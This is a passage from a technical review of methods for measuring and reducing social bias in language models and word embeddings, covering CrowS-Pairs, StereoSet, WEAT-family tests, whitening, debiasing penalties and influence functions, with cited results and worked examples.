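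CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet can both test claims that no pair of word lists captures, such as a statement about people who live in trailer parks. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT scored 60.5, RoBERTa (a BERT-type model trained on more text) 64.1, and ALBERT (another relative of BERT) 67.0. Nangia and colleagues also applied their scoring to part of StereoSet and got similar results, with 60.8 for BERT, 60.8 for RoBERTa and 68.2 for ALBERT.

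Small changes in these scores may be due to chance. The gender category of CrowS-Pairs has 262 pairs, so a model with no preference would score between about 44 and 56 in 95 per cent of cases. BERT's score of 58.0 is just outside that range. A score of 50 also does not prove neutrality, because the score counts preferences without regard to their strength, and strong preferences in opposite directions cancel out. Nangia and colleagues note that in an unbiased model the differences in likelihood between paired sentences would also cluster around zero.

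Both sets contain faulty items. When Nangia and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check samples from each, 80 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs items passed, but only 62 per cent of the StereoSet items did. Even some examples printed in their paper are faulty. One pair contrasts people from the Middle East with "People from the Canada", so a model may score the stereotype higher because the other sentence is ungrammatical. Another replaces "Mentally ill people" with "White people", which compares a disability with a race. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined these two sets and two others, and found that such benchmarks often lack a clear statement of what they measure.

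CrowS-Pairs also suits current chat models less well than it suits BERT. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that CrowS-Pairs works with models that generate text from left to right if researchers use ordinary sentence probabilities. But these probabilities include the probability of the name, which brings back the frequency problem that the original scoring was meant to avoid. The survey adds that the sentence pairs are short, isolated and centred on the United States.

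### How far the measures agree

Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards a Comprehensive Understanding and Accurate Evaluation of Societal Biases*, compared three measures on 21 transformer models. They ran WEAT on the vectors of word pieces, averaging them when a word was split. ALBERT, for example, split "Nichelle" into "niche" and "lle", and the average of those two vectors may not represent a name. The other two measures used sentences about emotions. Sequence likelihood compares the probabilities of whole sentences about men and women, and pronoun ranking extends the log-probability score.

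WEAT gave inconsistent results. In GPT-2 Large, the maths test had an effect size of 0.04, while the closely related science test had one of −0.46. The two sentence measures also contradicted each other. In the uncased version of DistilBERT, sentences about joy were associated more with men under sequence likelihood but more with women under pronoun ranking, and both results were significant. One reason is that many models assign higher probability to sentences about men in general, and only pronoun ranking corrects for this.

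Silva and colleagues then fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on a task about everyday situations, with and without a WEAT penalty. The penalty brought the three gender WEAT scores to within 0.01 of zero. But on pronoun ranking, the lean towards men in sentences about anger grew from 10.6 to 37.3 (these figures come from t-tests and are not on WEAT's scale). On sequence likelihood, the lean changed from 14.4 towards men to 7.7 towards women. For race, the sequence scores shrank by more than a third, while the pronoun scores moved further from zero.

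Silva and colleagues conclude that WEAT is an insufficient measure of bias in transformers. Their experiment shows that a model can have a WEAT score near zero and still have strong gender preferences in sentences. But the penalty targeted careers, maths and science, while the sentences were about anger, fear, sadness and joy, so it is still unclear whether the career stereotype persisted in sentences.

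Some of the conflict between earlier studies came from programming mistakes. In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) reran SEAT, CEAT and the log-probability score on eight association tests. They found that ELMo had appeared unbiased because the original SEAT code read out its character vectors instead of its word vectors. With the error corrected, ELMo's score on the test of names, careers and families rose from −0.38 to 1.38. A second team had built on the same code, and its ELMo score on that test rose from −0.10 to 1.41.

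Other differences are harder to explain. BERT's SEAT score on the same test rose from −0.34 to 1.05, turning a small reversed association into a large stereotyped one. Husse and Spitz attribute this to cleaner templates and a different version of the model, and describe such differences as slight. The log-probability score for flowers and insects was 0.87 in the original paper, but 0.41 in the rerun with shortened word lists and 0.09 with the full ones. Rare words were a particular problem because their probabilities were sometimes too small for the computer to handle.

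The table shows the correlations that Husse and Spitz found across the eight tests. "Sentence SEAT" uses one vector for the whole sentence, while "word SEAT" uses only the tested word's vector. OPT and BLOOM are larger models from 2022.

| Measures compared | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence SEAT and word SEAT | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Sentence SEAT and CEAT | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
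| Word SEAT and CEAT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

With eight tests, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The measures agree well for ELMo and fairly well for BLOOM, but for BERT none of the three correlations reaches that level. Husse and Spitz could run the log-probability score only on BERT, where its correlations with sentence SEAT, word SEAT and CEAT were 0.23, −0.14 and −0.12. They argue that published results become more alike once the errors are removed. That holds for ELMo, but it does not make the measures interchangeable.

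Their clearest practical finding is that word vectors give more significant results and larger effects than sentence vectors, perhaps because the rest of the sentence blurs the association. To measure gender bias, they recommend terms such as "woman" over first names, which also suggest age, religion and ethnicity. When a word was split into pieces, representing it by its first piece, its last piece or the average of its pieces made no apparent difference.

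### Vectors crowded into a narrow cone

SEAT and CEAT both depend on cosines between vectors, and in many transformers nearly all of these cosines are high because the vectors point in roughly the same direction. This property is called anisotropy. A large component shared by the vectors is enough to cause it. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting the shared component leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

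In their study of whitening, Ono and colleagues measured the mean cosine between randomly chosen vectors. It was 0.192 in GloVe and 0.059 in word2vec, which are static, but 0.821 in BERT, 0.954 in RoBERTa and 0.997 in GPT-2. In GPT-2 the cosines had a standard deviation of only 0.003. Because the effect size d is scale-invariant, it does not show how small this spread is.

Whitening replaces each vector x with

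z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the average vector in a large sample and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. Subtracting μ removes the shared component. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) then shrinks the directions with a lot of variation and stretches those with little. For the transformers, Ono and colleagues estimated μ and Σ from up to 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. They represented each test word by the average of its vectors in up to 20 sentences, so their scores are neither SEAT nor CEAT scores.

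After whitening, 12 of the 70 results from seven models and ten tests were no longer significant and 10 others had become significant, so 31 per cent changed. The table shows three of the tests for the five transformers. The last two transformers are versions of BERT and RoBERTa retrained with SimCSE, a method that spreads the vectors more evenly. An asterisk marks p below 0.05.

| Model | Mean cosine before | Names, career / family: d | Science / arts: d | Race, names from hiring study, long lists: d | Tests (of 10) that changed significance |
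|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.99* → 1.21* | 0.48 → 1.15* | 1.19* → 0.31 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1.44* → 1.17* | −0.28 → 0.50 | 0.32 → 0.51 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.30 → 0.59 | −0.54 → 0.81 | 0.94* → −0.33 | 5 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 1.55* → 1.12* | 0.59 → 0.98* | 0.21 → 0.43 | 4 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 1.61* → 0.99* | 0.00 → 0.70 | 0.86* → 1.07* | 3 |

An uncorrected score can therefore be too high or too low. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from race tests. RoBERTa had only one change despite its high mean cosine, so the mean cosine alone does not predict how unreliable a model's scores are.

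For GPT-2, there is good reason to trust the corrected scores more. Before whitening, the model appeared to associate pleasant words more with weapons than with musical instruments (d = −0.87). After whitening, it showed the expected association with instruments (d = 1.05). The correlation between its cosines and human judgements of word similarity also rose, from 0.26 to 0.62 on one standard list. But whitening can also do damage. In SimCSE-RoBERTa, it reduced the same harmless association between instruments and pleasant words from 1.47 to 0.15. Ono and colleagues did not test how much the results depend on the reference text. They recommend reporting scores from before and after the correction. The log-probability score, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs avoid the problem because they do not use cosines.

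### When the sentence states the gender

Another weakness of contextual vectors as a measure of bias is that they may respond too little to context. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books. They found a gender direction in the model's vector space by training a linear classifier to separate the contextual vectors of male and female words, such as "king" and "queen". They then computed the vector of the job title in 5,148 sentences such as "The woman is a plumber" and checked whether it fell on the side that matched the subject's gender.

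It did so in 82.5 per cent of the sentences that fitted the stereotype but in only 43.7 per cent of those that contradicted it, which is worse than guessing. For sentences about women in jobs typical of men, the figure was 9 per cent when the job title had no feminine ending and 83 per cent when it had one, as in "directrice" for a female director. The form of the job title affected its vector far more than the subject of the sentence did.

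Part of this effect comes from Dutch, whose neutral job titles were historically masculine, and the model learned from only 26 million words. A vector for "plumber" on the male side also doesn't necessarily lead to a mistake, because the model could still get the subject's gender from the vector for "woman". Klein and colleagues did not test the model's performance on a task. But their result shows that a score calculated from a word's contextual vector may largely reflect the word's usual associations, even when the sentence contradicts them.

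### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rows of the embedding table change? | WEAT on the input embeddings | The gap between the means and the average size of the word scores |
| Does an association persist across everyday contexts? | CEAT, with the same sentences for every model | The spread of effect sizes, the mean cosine, and scores before and after whitening |
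| Does a stated circumstance, such as success at work, change an association? | SEAT with purpose-written templates and word vectors | Results for several wordings |
| Does a job or trait change which group the model predicts? | Log-probability score | The raw probabilities and the priors |
| Does the model prefer stereotyped statements about many groups? | CrowS-Pairs or StereoSet, after removing faulty items | The number of items, the size of the preferences and a language modelling score |
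| Does a word's vector follow the gender stated in the sentence? | Projection on a gender direction, as in the Dutch study | Separate figures for sentences that fit and contradict the stereotype |

Access to the model also limits which measures can be used. Guo and Caliskan could not include GPT-3 because its interface did not supply vectors. SEAT, CEAT and whitening all need vectors, so they cannot be used on any model that returns only text. The sentence-pair tests can still be used if the interface gives token probabilities.

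For a model trained with a cosine penalty, at least one check should use probabilities instead of cosines. The check should cover the same stereotype as the penalty but use different words. If they covered different stereotypes, that difference could explain a disagreement between the probability and cosine results, as it might in the experiment with RoBERTa.

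## Writing an association test into the training objective

*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes adding a fairness measure to the loss as a common way to reduce bias. For an association penalty, the effect size d, from WEAT or SEAT, is an obvious candidate because it condenses an association into one number:

total loss = prediction loss + λ|d|

The prediction loss can be a language model's cross-entropy or the loss on a task such as sorting reviews. Some developers may prefer λd² to λ|d|.

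### Why the score needs an absolute value or a square

If the penalty were λd, gradient descent would keep lowering d past zero towards −2, where women's names lie closer to career words and men's names closer to family words. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for debiasing, notes that a negative WEAT score indicates an anti-stereotypical association. Such an association is still a bias, and neither |d| nor d² rewards it, because both are lowest at zero.

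In Silva and colleagues' RoBERTa experiment, the penalty was λ times the sum of four WEAT scores, for maths, race, careers and science. The published formula has no absolute values, so as written, a score of −1 on one test would cancel a score of 1 on another, and training could keep lowering the sum until all four associations were fully reversed. The scores ended near zero, so the code probably used absolute values or squares.

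For positive d, the slope of the absolute-value penalty λ|d| stays at λ however small d gets, while the slope of the squared penalty λd² is 2λd, which shrinks toward zero as d does. Suppose d would be 1.8 without a penalty, and moving it raises the prediction loss by 0.05 × (1.8 − d)². With λ = 0.1, training settles at d = 0.8 for the absolute value and 0.6 for the square. With λ = 0.18, the absolute value brings d to exactly zero, while the square leaves it at 0.39. But the slope of the absolute value jumps from −λ to λ at zero, so d may oscillate around zero instead of settling there.

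### How the gradient reaches the weights

Gradient descent can act on d because cosines, averages and standard deviations all have derivatives, except when a vector has length zero or all the target words have the same score. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, give the derivative of a cosine with respect to one entry of the vector a:

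∂cos(a, b) / ∂aᵢ = bᵢ / (|a| |b|) − cos(a, b) × aᵢ / |a|²

The first term moves a towards b. The second removes the part of that move that would only change a's length, which does not affect the cosine. A cosine penalty therefore rotates vectors without changing their length, as long as the steps are small.

The software then computes the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights that produced the vectors. In a static WEAT penalty, the vectors are rows of the embedding table, so the gradient is zero outside the rows of the listed words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about GloVe. The test of names, careers and families uses 32 words, whose rows hold 9,600 of the 120 million numbers in the GloVe table, or 0.008 per cent. The penalty affects other rows only indirectly, when training on the prediction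 loss adjusts them to the rows that moved. It also moves the rows of attribute words such as "salary" and "wedding", unless the developer freezes them.

A SEAT penalty uses the vectors the model produces after processing a sentence such as "This is Katie." These vectors depend on the embedding rows for "This" and "is" as well as the name, and on the attention and feedforward weights in every layer below the one that supplies the vector. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, traced the gradient of the absolute SEAT score back to attention steps in all layers. A SEAT penalty can therefore change how a model processes names, which a static penalty can do only indirectly. But the model uses the same weights for every other sentence, so the penalty may have side effects. It also takes more computation, because the model must process all the template sentences at each step, whereas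 a static penalty only requires looking up the embedding rows.

### Penalising a gender direction

A penalty can also act on a direction in the vector space instead of a test score. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, built theirs in three steps:

1. For each pair of words such as "man" and "woman", take half the difference between the two vectors.
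2. Find the main directions in which these differences point, keeping enough directions to cover 50 per cent of the variation. These directions, each of length 1, form the columns of a matrix B.
3. Put the vectors of the words that should be neutral into the rows of a matrix N, and penalise their projections onto the columns of B.

The penalty is

λ‖NB‖² = λ × sum of (w · g)² over all words w in N and all directions g in B

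For a single fixed direction g, the gradient for each word w is 2λ(w · g)g. Each step reduces the word's component along g, and words with a larger component move further. Bordia and Bowman updated N and the pair differences at every training step because the embedding table keeps changing.

This penalty is more closely related to WEAT than it looks. Schröder and colleagues rewrite WEAT's score for a single word as

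s(w, A, B) = (w / |w|) · (â − b̂)

where â and b̂ are the averages of the two lists of attribute vectors, after scaling each vector to length 1. If the attributes are male and female words, â − b̂ is a gender direction, and s is also a projection. WEAT averages the projections within each target list, so opposite leanings cancel, and then divides by the spread. The direction penalty squares every projection before adding them up, so nothing cancels. With one direction, it is the sum of the squared RIPA scores, the measure that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed as a replacement for WEAT.

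The result depends on how well the direction represents gender. Schröder and colleagues computed 25 gender directions in BERT, each from one pair of words, and found very low correlations between them. The main direction mostly reflected two pairs, and it matched the other 23 better when those two were left out. Developers can check for this by comparing the main direction with each pair's direction.

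Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, removing every direction spanned by the pair differences is equivalent to training on text in which the paired words are interchangeable. The proof covers word2vec and GloVe, applies only to the listed pairs, and fails if the vectors are first scaled to length 1. Bordia and Bowman's 50 per cent cut-off loses this guarantee because it removes only the main directions. For one of their text collections, they used 15 pairs and 400-dimensional vectors, so removing the full span could take out up to 15 dimensions, which may also carry information unrelated to gender.

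### Word lists, layers and timing

The word lists determine which associations the penalty covers. Yang and colleagues used 222 pairs of gendered words and 84 stereotyped words for gender, but only three pairs and ten stereotyped words for race. With so few words, a change in one vector can alter the score considerably. Bordia and Bowman made a separate list for each collection of text, because both words in a pair have to occur in it. Their lists have "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones. The swap doesn't affect their gender direction, because reversing the difference between two vectors leaves it on the same line. It would matter in a WEAT list, because it would put a female word among the male attributes.

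A penalty on d also has to use the complete lists at every step. If each step used only one random word from each target list to save time, d would always have its maximum size, so its gradient would be zero and the penalty would do nothing.

A developer using a contextual penalty must choose which layers to penalise. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes measuring WEAT in BERT by giving the model each word alone, between start and end markers, and averaging the effect sizes from all hidden layers. In a penalty, the developer should take absolute values before averaging, since scores of 0.8 and −0.8 in two layers would otherwise cancel. If only a middle layer is penalised, later layers could restore the association. Penalising the final layer avoids this problem, but the vectors there may be crowded into a narrow cone. Ono and colleagues estimated their whitening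 correction once per model, which suits a finished model. Vectors keep changing during training, so a developer who includes whitening in the penalty would have to re-estimate it regularly.

Bordia and Bowman tried values of λ from 0.001 to 1.0 and found that raising λ reduced bias in the generated text only up to a point, beyond which the model became unstable. A λ that works for one formula may be useless for another. For GloVe's association of names with careers and families, d is 1.81 but the gap between the means is only 0.158, so a penalty on the gap would need a λ about 11 times as large to start at the same size. Some developers add a term to protect the model's abilities. *Bridging the Fairness Gap* (2025) includes a loss meant to preserve the model's representations, and removing it noticeably lowered both accuracy on a sentiment task and the combined StereoSet score, icat.

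Bordia and Bowman applied their penalty while training a model from scratch, and Silva and colleagues applied theirs while fine-tuning RoBERTa. Fine-tuning takes less compute. If it is the last stage of training, the penalty also stays active until the model is finished, whereas further training without the penalty can bring the association back. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in two classification tasks that reducing intrinsic bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce bias in the tasks themselves.

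WEAT compares two groups at a time. To cover more, a developer can add up the absolute effect sizes for all pairs of groups, but five groups make ten pairs. *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (2020) uses WEAT effect sizes to debias static vectors for several groups at once. Schröder and colleagues define a word as unbiased if it is equally similar, on average, to every group's attribute words. A developer could instead penalize the variance of these average similarities across groups, which would cover any number of groups in one term.

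### How the score can fall while the bias remains

Suppose the four words in the worked example for WEAT are job titles, and a positive score means that a title leans towards male words. The table shows one way training could change their scores.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in X | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.30, −0.14 |
| Scores in Y | −0.08, −0.04 | −0.28, 0.16 |
| Gap between the means | 0.14 | 0.14 |
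| Standard deviation | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Effect size d | 1.67 | 0.53 |
| Average size of the scores, ignoring signs | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The effect size falls by two thirds, which looks like successful debiasing. But the gap has not changed, and every job title has become more strongly gendered. Two have also switched gender. The effect size is lower only because the scores within each list are further apart. (With n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation, the fall is from 1.92 to 0.61.)

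The derivative of d shows that training has a reason to move in this direction. For a word in X with score s,

∂d / ∂s = 1 / (nσ) − d(s − m) / ((2n − 1)σ²)

where n is the number of words in each list, σ is the standard deviation and m is the mean of all the scores. For a word in Y, the first term has a minus sign. The first term narrows the gap between the lists, and the second widens the spread. For the four original scores, the derivatives are −1.1, 2.0, 1.1 and −2.0. Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative, so it raises 0.10 and lowers −0.08. The two most strongly gendered words become more gendered at first.

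If the four scores could move freely and nothing else affected them, many small steps would end at 0.083 and −0.063 for X, and −0.063 and 0.083 for Y. Then d would be zero, but the average size of the scores would be 0.073, slightly higher than at the start. Because d is scale-invariant, its gradient never shrinks all the differences between scores together. Real training would take a different path, since the scores depend on shared vectors and the prediction loss also affects them, but a penalty on d still wouldn't reward reducing the average size of the scores.

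A penalty can also overfit to the listed words. A static penalty may move "Amy" and "Donna" until the score is zero while an unlisted name such as "Emily" keeps its old associations. Brunet and colleagues found evidence that associations extend well beyond the lists. In their study, some of the newspaper articles that most affected a test of gender, science and arts contained none of the listed science or arts words, only synonyms together with gendered words. Testing words left out of the penalty would reveal this overfitting.

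Later layers of a transformer can also recover gender from the surrounding words, such as "she" in "Kate said she was late", and a static penalty does not act on those layers' weights. This may explain why the RoBERTa model had WEAT scores near zero but stronger preferences in the pronoun test. A SEAT penalty does act on those weights, but a template such as "This is Katie." contains no pronoun, so it doesn't train the model to use clues from context differently.

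A different formula can fix some of these failures but may create others:

| Penalty | Can opposite leanings cancel? | Can it fall because the scores spread out? | Another way to lower it without removing the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size, absolute or squared | Yes | Yes | Changing only the listed words |
| Squared gap between the means | Yes | No | Making the attribute lists more alike |
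| Average of s² over the target words | No | No | Making the attribute lists more alike |
| Projection onto a gender direction | No | No | Shortening the word vectors |

If the four original scores could move freely, a penalty on the gap alone would change them to 0.03 and −0.01 for X, and −0.01 and 0.03 for Y. Their average size would be 0.02, much better than the 0.073 from penalising d. A penalty on the average of s² would bring all four to zero. But s also shrinks if training moves the vectors for "he" and "she" together, which destroys a distinction the model needs. Freezing the attribute vectors prevents this in a static table. In a contextual model, s would also shrink if all the vectors crowded closer together, so the penalty should subtract the average vector before computing the cosines.

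Changing the formula does not help with unlisted words or later layers. For these, the penalty has to cover more words and more varied sentences, or act on the model's predictions. On a measure of bias in the embeddings, a prediction-based loss in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019) even did better than Bordia and Bowman's penalty.

### Tracing a score to training sentences

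The derivative of a bias score can also help to find the sentences that caused the bias. An influence function estimates how a model's loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. It normally uses the same kind of loss for training and testing. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay proved that the test loss can be any differentiable score, and called the result a cross-loss influence function. With |d| as the test loss, the influence of a training example z is

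influence(z) = −∇|d| · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on z, and ∇|d| is the gradient of the absolute effect size. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse converts the gradient for z into the change in weights that extra emphasis on z would cause. A positive influence means that more emphasis on z would raise |d|.

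Silva, Chopra and Gombolay first checked the method on artificial data in three clusters, where they could remove each point, retrain the model and measure the true effect. For about 65 per cent of points, the correlation between estimated and true influence was above 0.8, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary influence functions. They then trained word2vec-type vectors on 180,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had marked as biased, and separately on the editors' neutral versions. To reduce the measured bias, they trained further on sentences that lowered |d| and reversed the training steps for sentences that raised it. The table compares the results with the 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which removes a bias direction from finished vectors.

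| Training text | Test | Original d | After removing a bias direction | After using influential sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Gender and careers | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Biased | Gender and maths | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Biased | Gender and arts | −0.43 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Biased | Race and pleasantness | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Neutral | Gender and careers | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.01 |
| Neutral | Gender and maths | 0.66 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
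| Neutral | Gender and arts | −0.82 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Neutral | Race and pleasantness | 0.55 | 0.71 | −0.07 |

The neutral versions had stronger associations than the biased ones in three of the four tests. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay explain that ordinary factual sentences, such as one about a man who left NASA and continued in research, also link men with science. Removing opinionated language does not remove these links.

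Two of the sentences in the neutral text that most influenced the race score defined Islamophobia and Jewish self-hatred, although they contained no pleasant words and none of the names in the test. African-American names had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 with religious terms, compared with 0.06 for European-American names. Sentences linking religion with hatred could therefore affect the race score indirectly, and someone searching the text for names would have missed them.

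The near-zero scores are weaker evidence of debiasing than they appear. The sentences that lowered the scores were rarely neutral, and many had the opposite bias, such as one linking female students with programming. After 1,000 rounds of correction on the biased text, the career association had reversed. The correction for race used only five sentences, which can hardly have removed racial stereotypes from a vocabulary of 25,355 words. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay also evaluated the corrected vectors with the same tests they had used to select the sentences, so the results do not rule out overfitting to the word lists.

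Brunet and colleagues had earlier developed a version for GloVe and tested it by removing articles from 20 years of the New York Times and retraining. The estimates closely matched the measured changes, with r² of at least 0.985. Removing 0.07 per cent of the articles reversed the association of gender with science and arts. Word2vec vectors trained without the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1 per cent of the total, had an effect size of 0.11 instead of 1.35. This is stronger evidence than a correction to finished vectors, because the reduction carried over to a different training method. But many of the influential articles dealt with astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are among the rarest words on the lists, so part of the reduction may reflect changes in a few vectors.

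Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to large language models in *Concept Influence*. They replace the test loss with v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's internal vector for a text x and v is a direction that represents a concept. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, using the traits "evil" and sycophancy. Removing the most influential training examples and retraining substantially reduced the targeted trait. A simpler version, which only projects each training example onto v, was about 20 times faster and in many cases performed about as well as ordinary influence functions. With a gender direction as v, the method could trace a contextual association to its training examples without relying on the effect size d.

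## Results of penalising static vectors

Bordia and Bowman tested their gender-direction penalty on the input embeddings of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. They trained the models on three text collections: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and a small sample of CNN/Daily Mail news articles. They also tried penalising the input and output embeddings together, but perplexity rose much more, so they reported results only for the input embeddings. They acknowledge that a model penalised this way can still learn bias in its other weights.

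### Bias in the text the models generated

Each model generated about a million words. Bordia and Bowman then scored every word in this output, leaving out gendered words and very common words such as "the":

bias(w) = log( P(w | female words) / P(w | male words) )

P(w | female words) measures how often w occurs near words such as "she" and "woman". A positive bias(w) means w leans female. The average of |bias(w)| over all words measures how strongly the text links words to one gender. If the logarithms are natural, an average of 0.51 means a typical word is about 1.7 times as likely to occur near words for one gender as near words for the other.

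The scores also depend on how the measure weights words by distance. One version weights the ten words on either side equally and ignores the rest. The other includes words at all distances, but their weight shrinks by 5 per cent with each word further away. The table gives the average bias under both versions.

| Text | λ | Average bias, ten-word window | Average bias, all distances | Perplexity |
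|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0 | 0.74 | 2.23 | 62.6 |
| | 0.01 | 0.63 | 2.56 | 62.8 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.91 | 62.5 |
| | 1.0 | 0.84 | 2.42 | 62.6 |
| WikiText-2 | 0 | 0.70 | 3.48 | 67.7 |
| | 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.88 | 67.8 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.25 | 69.1 |
| | 1.0 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 69.6 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 118.0 |
| | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 116.5 |
| | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 116.2 |
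| | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.71 | 120.6 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, a λ of 0.5 cut the average bias in the ten-word window by a third, and perplexity fell slightly. But the average bias nearly doubled when measured over all distances. Bordia and Bowman write that the two versions of the measure show the same pattern, but this is true only on WikiText-2. On the other two datasets, every model with a penalty had a higher average bias over all distances than the model without one.

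They recommend instead using the slope of a line that predicts each word's bias in the generated text from its bias in the training text. On CNN/Daily Mail with λ at 0.5, the slope fell from 0.22 to 0.14 in the ten-word window and from 0.29 to 0.20 over all distances. This is compatible with the increase in the all-distance average. Judging by the published spreads, the correlation between all-distance scores in the training and generated text fell from about 0.5 to 0.16, though this is a rough figure because they removed outliers before fitting the line. The model may have copied fewer stereotypes from its training text while producing new, unrelated associations. Some of the increase may also be noise, since a rare word that happens to occur near "she" twice and "he" once gets a large score. They give one result per setting, so the size of the noise is unknown.

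Raising λ did not steadily reduce bias. On WikiText-2, the ten-word average was lowest at λ = 0.01, returned to its starting value at 0.5, fell to 0.65 at 0.8 and was highest at 1.0. The score for "manager" went from −1.60 without a penalty to −0.04 at 0.01, then to −1.08, −0.30 and −1.06 at the three highest settings. At λ = 1.0, the ten-word average was higher than without a penalty on all three collections.

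Bordia and Bowman attribute the reversal to instability at high λ, citing rising perplexity. But at λ = 1.0 perplexity was only 0.1 to 2.8 per cent higher than without a penalty, which is weak evidence of instability. They never report the size of the projection that the penalty was meant to shrink, which would be more informative. If it fell steadily as λ rose, the rest of the network was probably compensating for the change; if not, the optimisation itself failed. They acknowledge that their models very likely still contain significant bias that their measure cannot detect.

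### Editing vectors until WEAT is zero

HardWEAT and SoftWEAT, the two methods in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, edit word vectors after training to minimise WEAT scores for gender, race and religion together. Although neither method is a training penalty, both show what can happen to static vectors when WEAT scores are minimised without a prediction loss to limit the changes.

HardWEAT finds one direction for each of the three categories and averages the directions, giving more weight to categories with more measured bias. It makes every neutral word perpendicular to this average. It then discards the positions of the words that name the groups and spaces those words evenly around circles, so that no group is closer than another to any list of attribute words. HardWEAT brought the average effect size to 0.0 for all three categories in GloVe, fastText and word2vec.

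The new positions carry little information about what the group words mean. On RG65, a list of human similarity ratings, the correlation with GloVe's cosines fell from 76.0 to 63.4 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). The list has only 65 pairs, so a few displaced words can lower the score a lot. On six other lists the score fell by between 0 and 4.1 points, with no change on the list of verbs. The damage was therefore concentrated, as expected from a method that mainly moves the names of groups.

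SoftWEAT moves words less drastically. If a group's words lie close to certain attribute words, it shifts them and their nearest neighbours towards a direction perpendicular to those attributes. A setting between 0 and 1, also called λ although it is not a penalty weight, determines how far they move. The table shows the average effect size for religion.

| Setting | GloVe | fastText | word2vec |
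|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

In fastText, gender and race bias were both lowest at a setting of 0.4. As the setting rose to 1.0, both scores nearly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.32 for gender and from 0.16 to 0.31 for race.

Bias can rise again because moving a word away from one set of attributes moves it towards something else. Suppose male words have a cosine similarity of 0.30 with science words, and both male and female words have a cosine similarity of 0.10 with words about aggression. SoftWEAT moves the male words towards a direction perpendicular to science. If that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the aggression words, the male words end up near 0.25 too. This removes their association with science but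 creates a gap of about 0.15 between male and female words in their association with aggression.

The method tries to prevent this by choosing the perpendicular direction with the lowest average effect size. But by default, only associations with an effect size above 0.6 determine which directions are available, so a weaker one can grow. WEAT also compares groups, so making one group perpendicular to an attribute produces a score of zero only if the other group is equally distant from it. *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* doesn't explain why the rebound was so much stronger in fastText than in GloVe. A training penalty on several WEAT tests could have the same side effect on any association outside its lists.

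With the milder method at its full setting, GloVe's average effect sizes were 0.09 for gender, 0.19 for race and 0.16 for religion, and its RG65 score was 71.4. HardWEAT brought the effect sizes to zero but had a lower RG65 score of 63.4, so the milder method is better if some remaining bias is acceptable.

### Reweighting the training text

Another approach leaves the vectors alone and changes how much each document counts. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, borrowed the idea from historians, who give less weight to an unreliable source instead of throwing it away. The method has three steps:

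1. Train GloVe in the usual way.
2. Use the influence estimates of Brunet and colleagues to calculate how much each document raises or lowers a chosen WEAT score.
3. Reduce the word counts from documents that raise the score, increase those from documents that lower it, and recalculate the vectors of the WEAT words.

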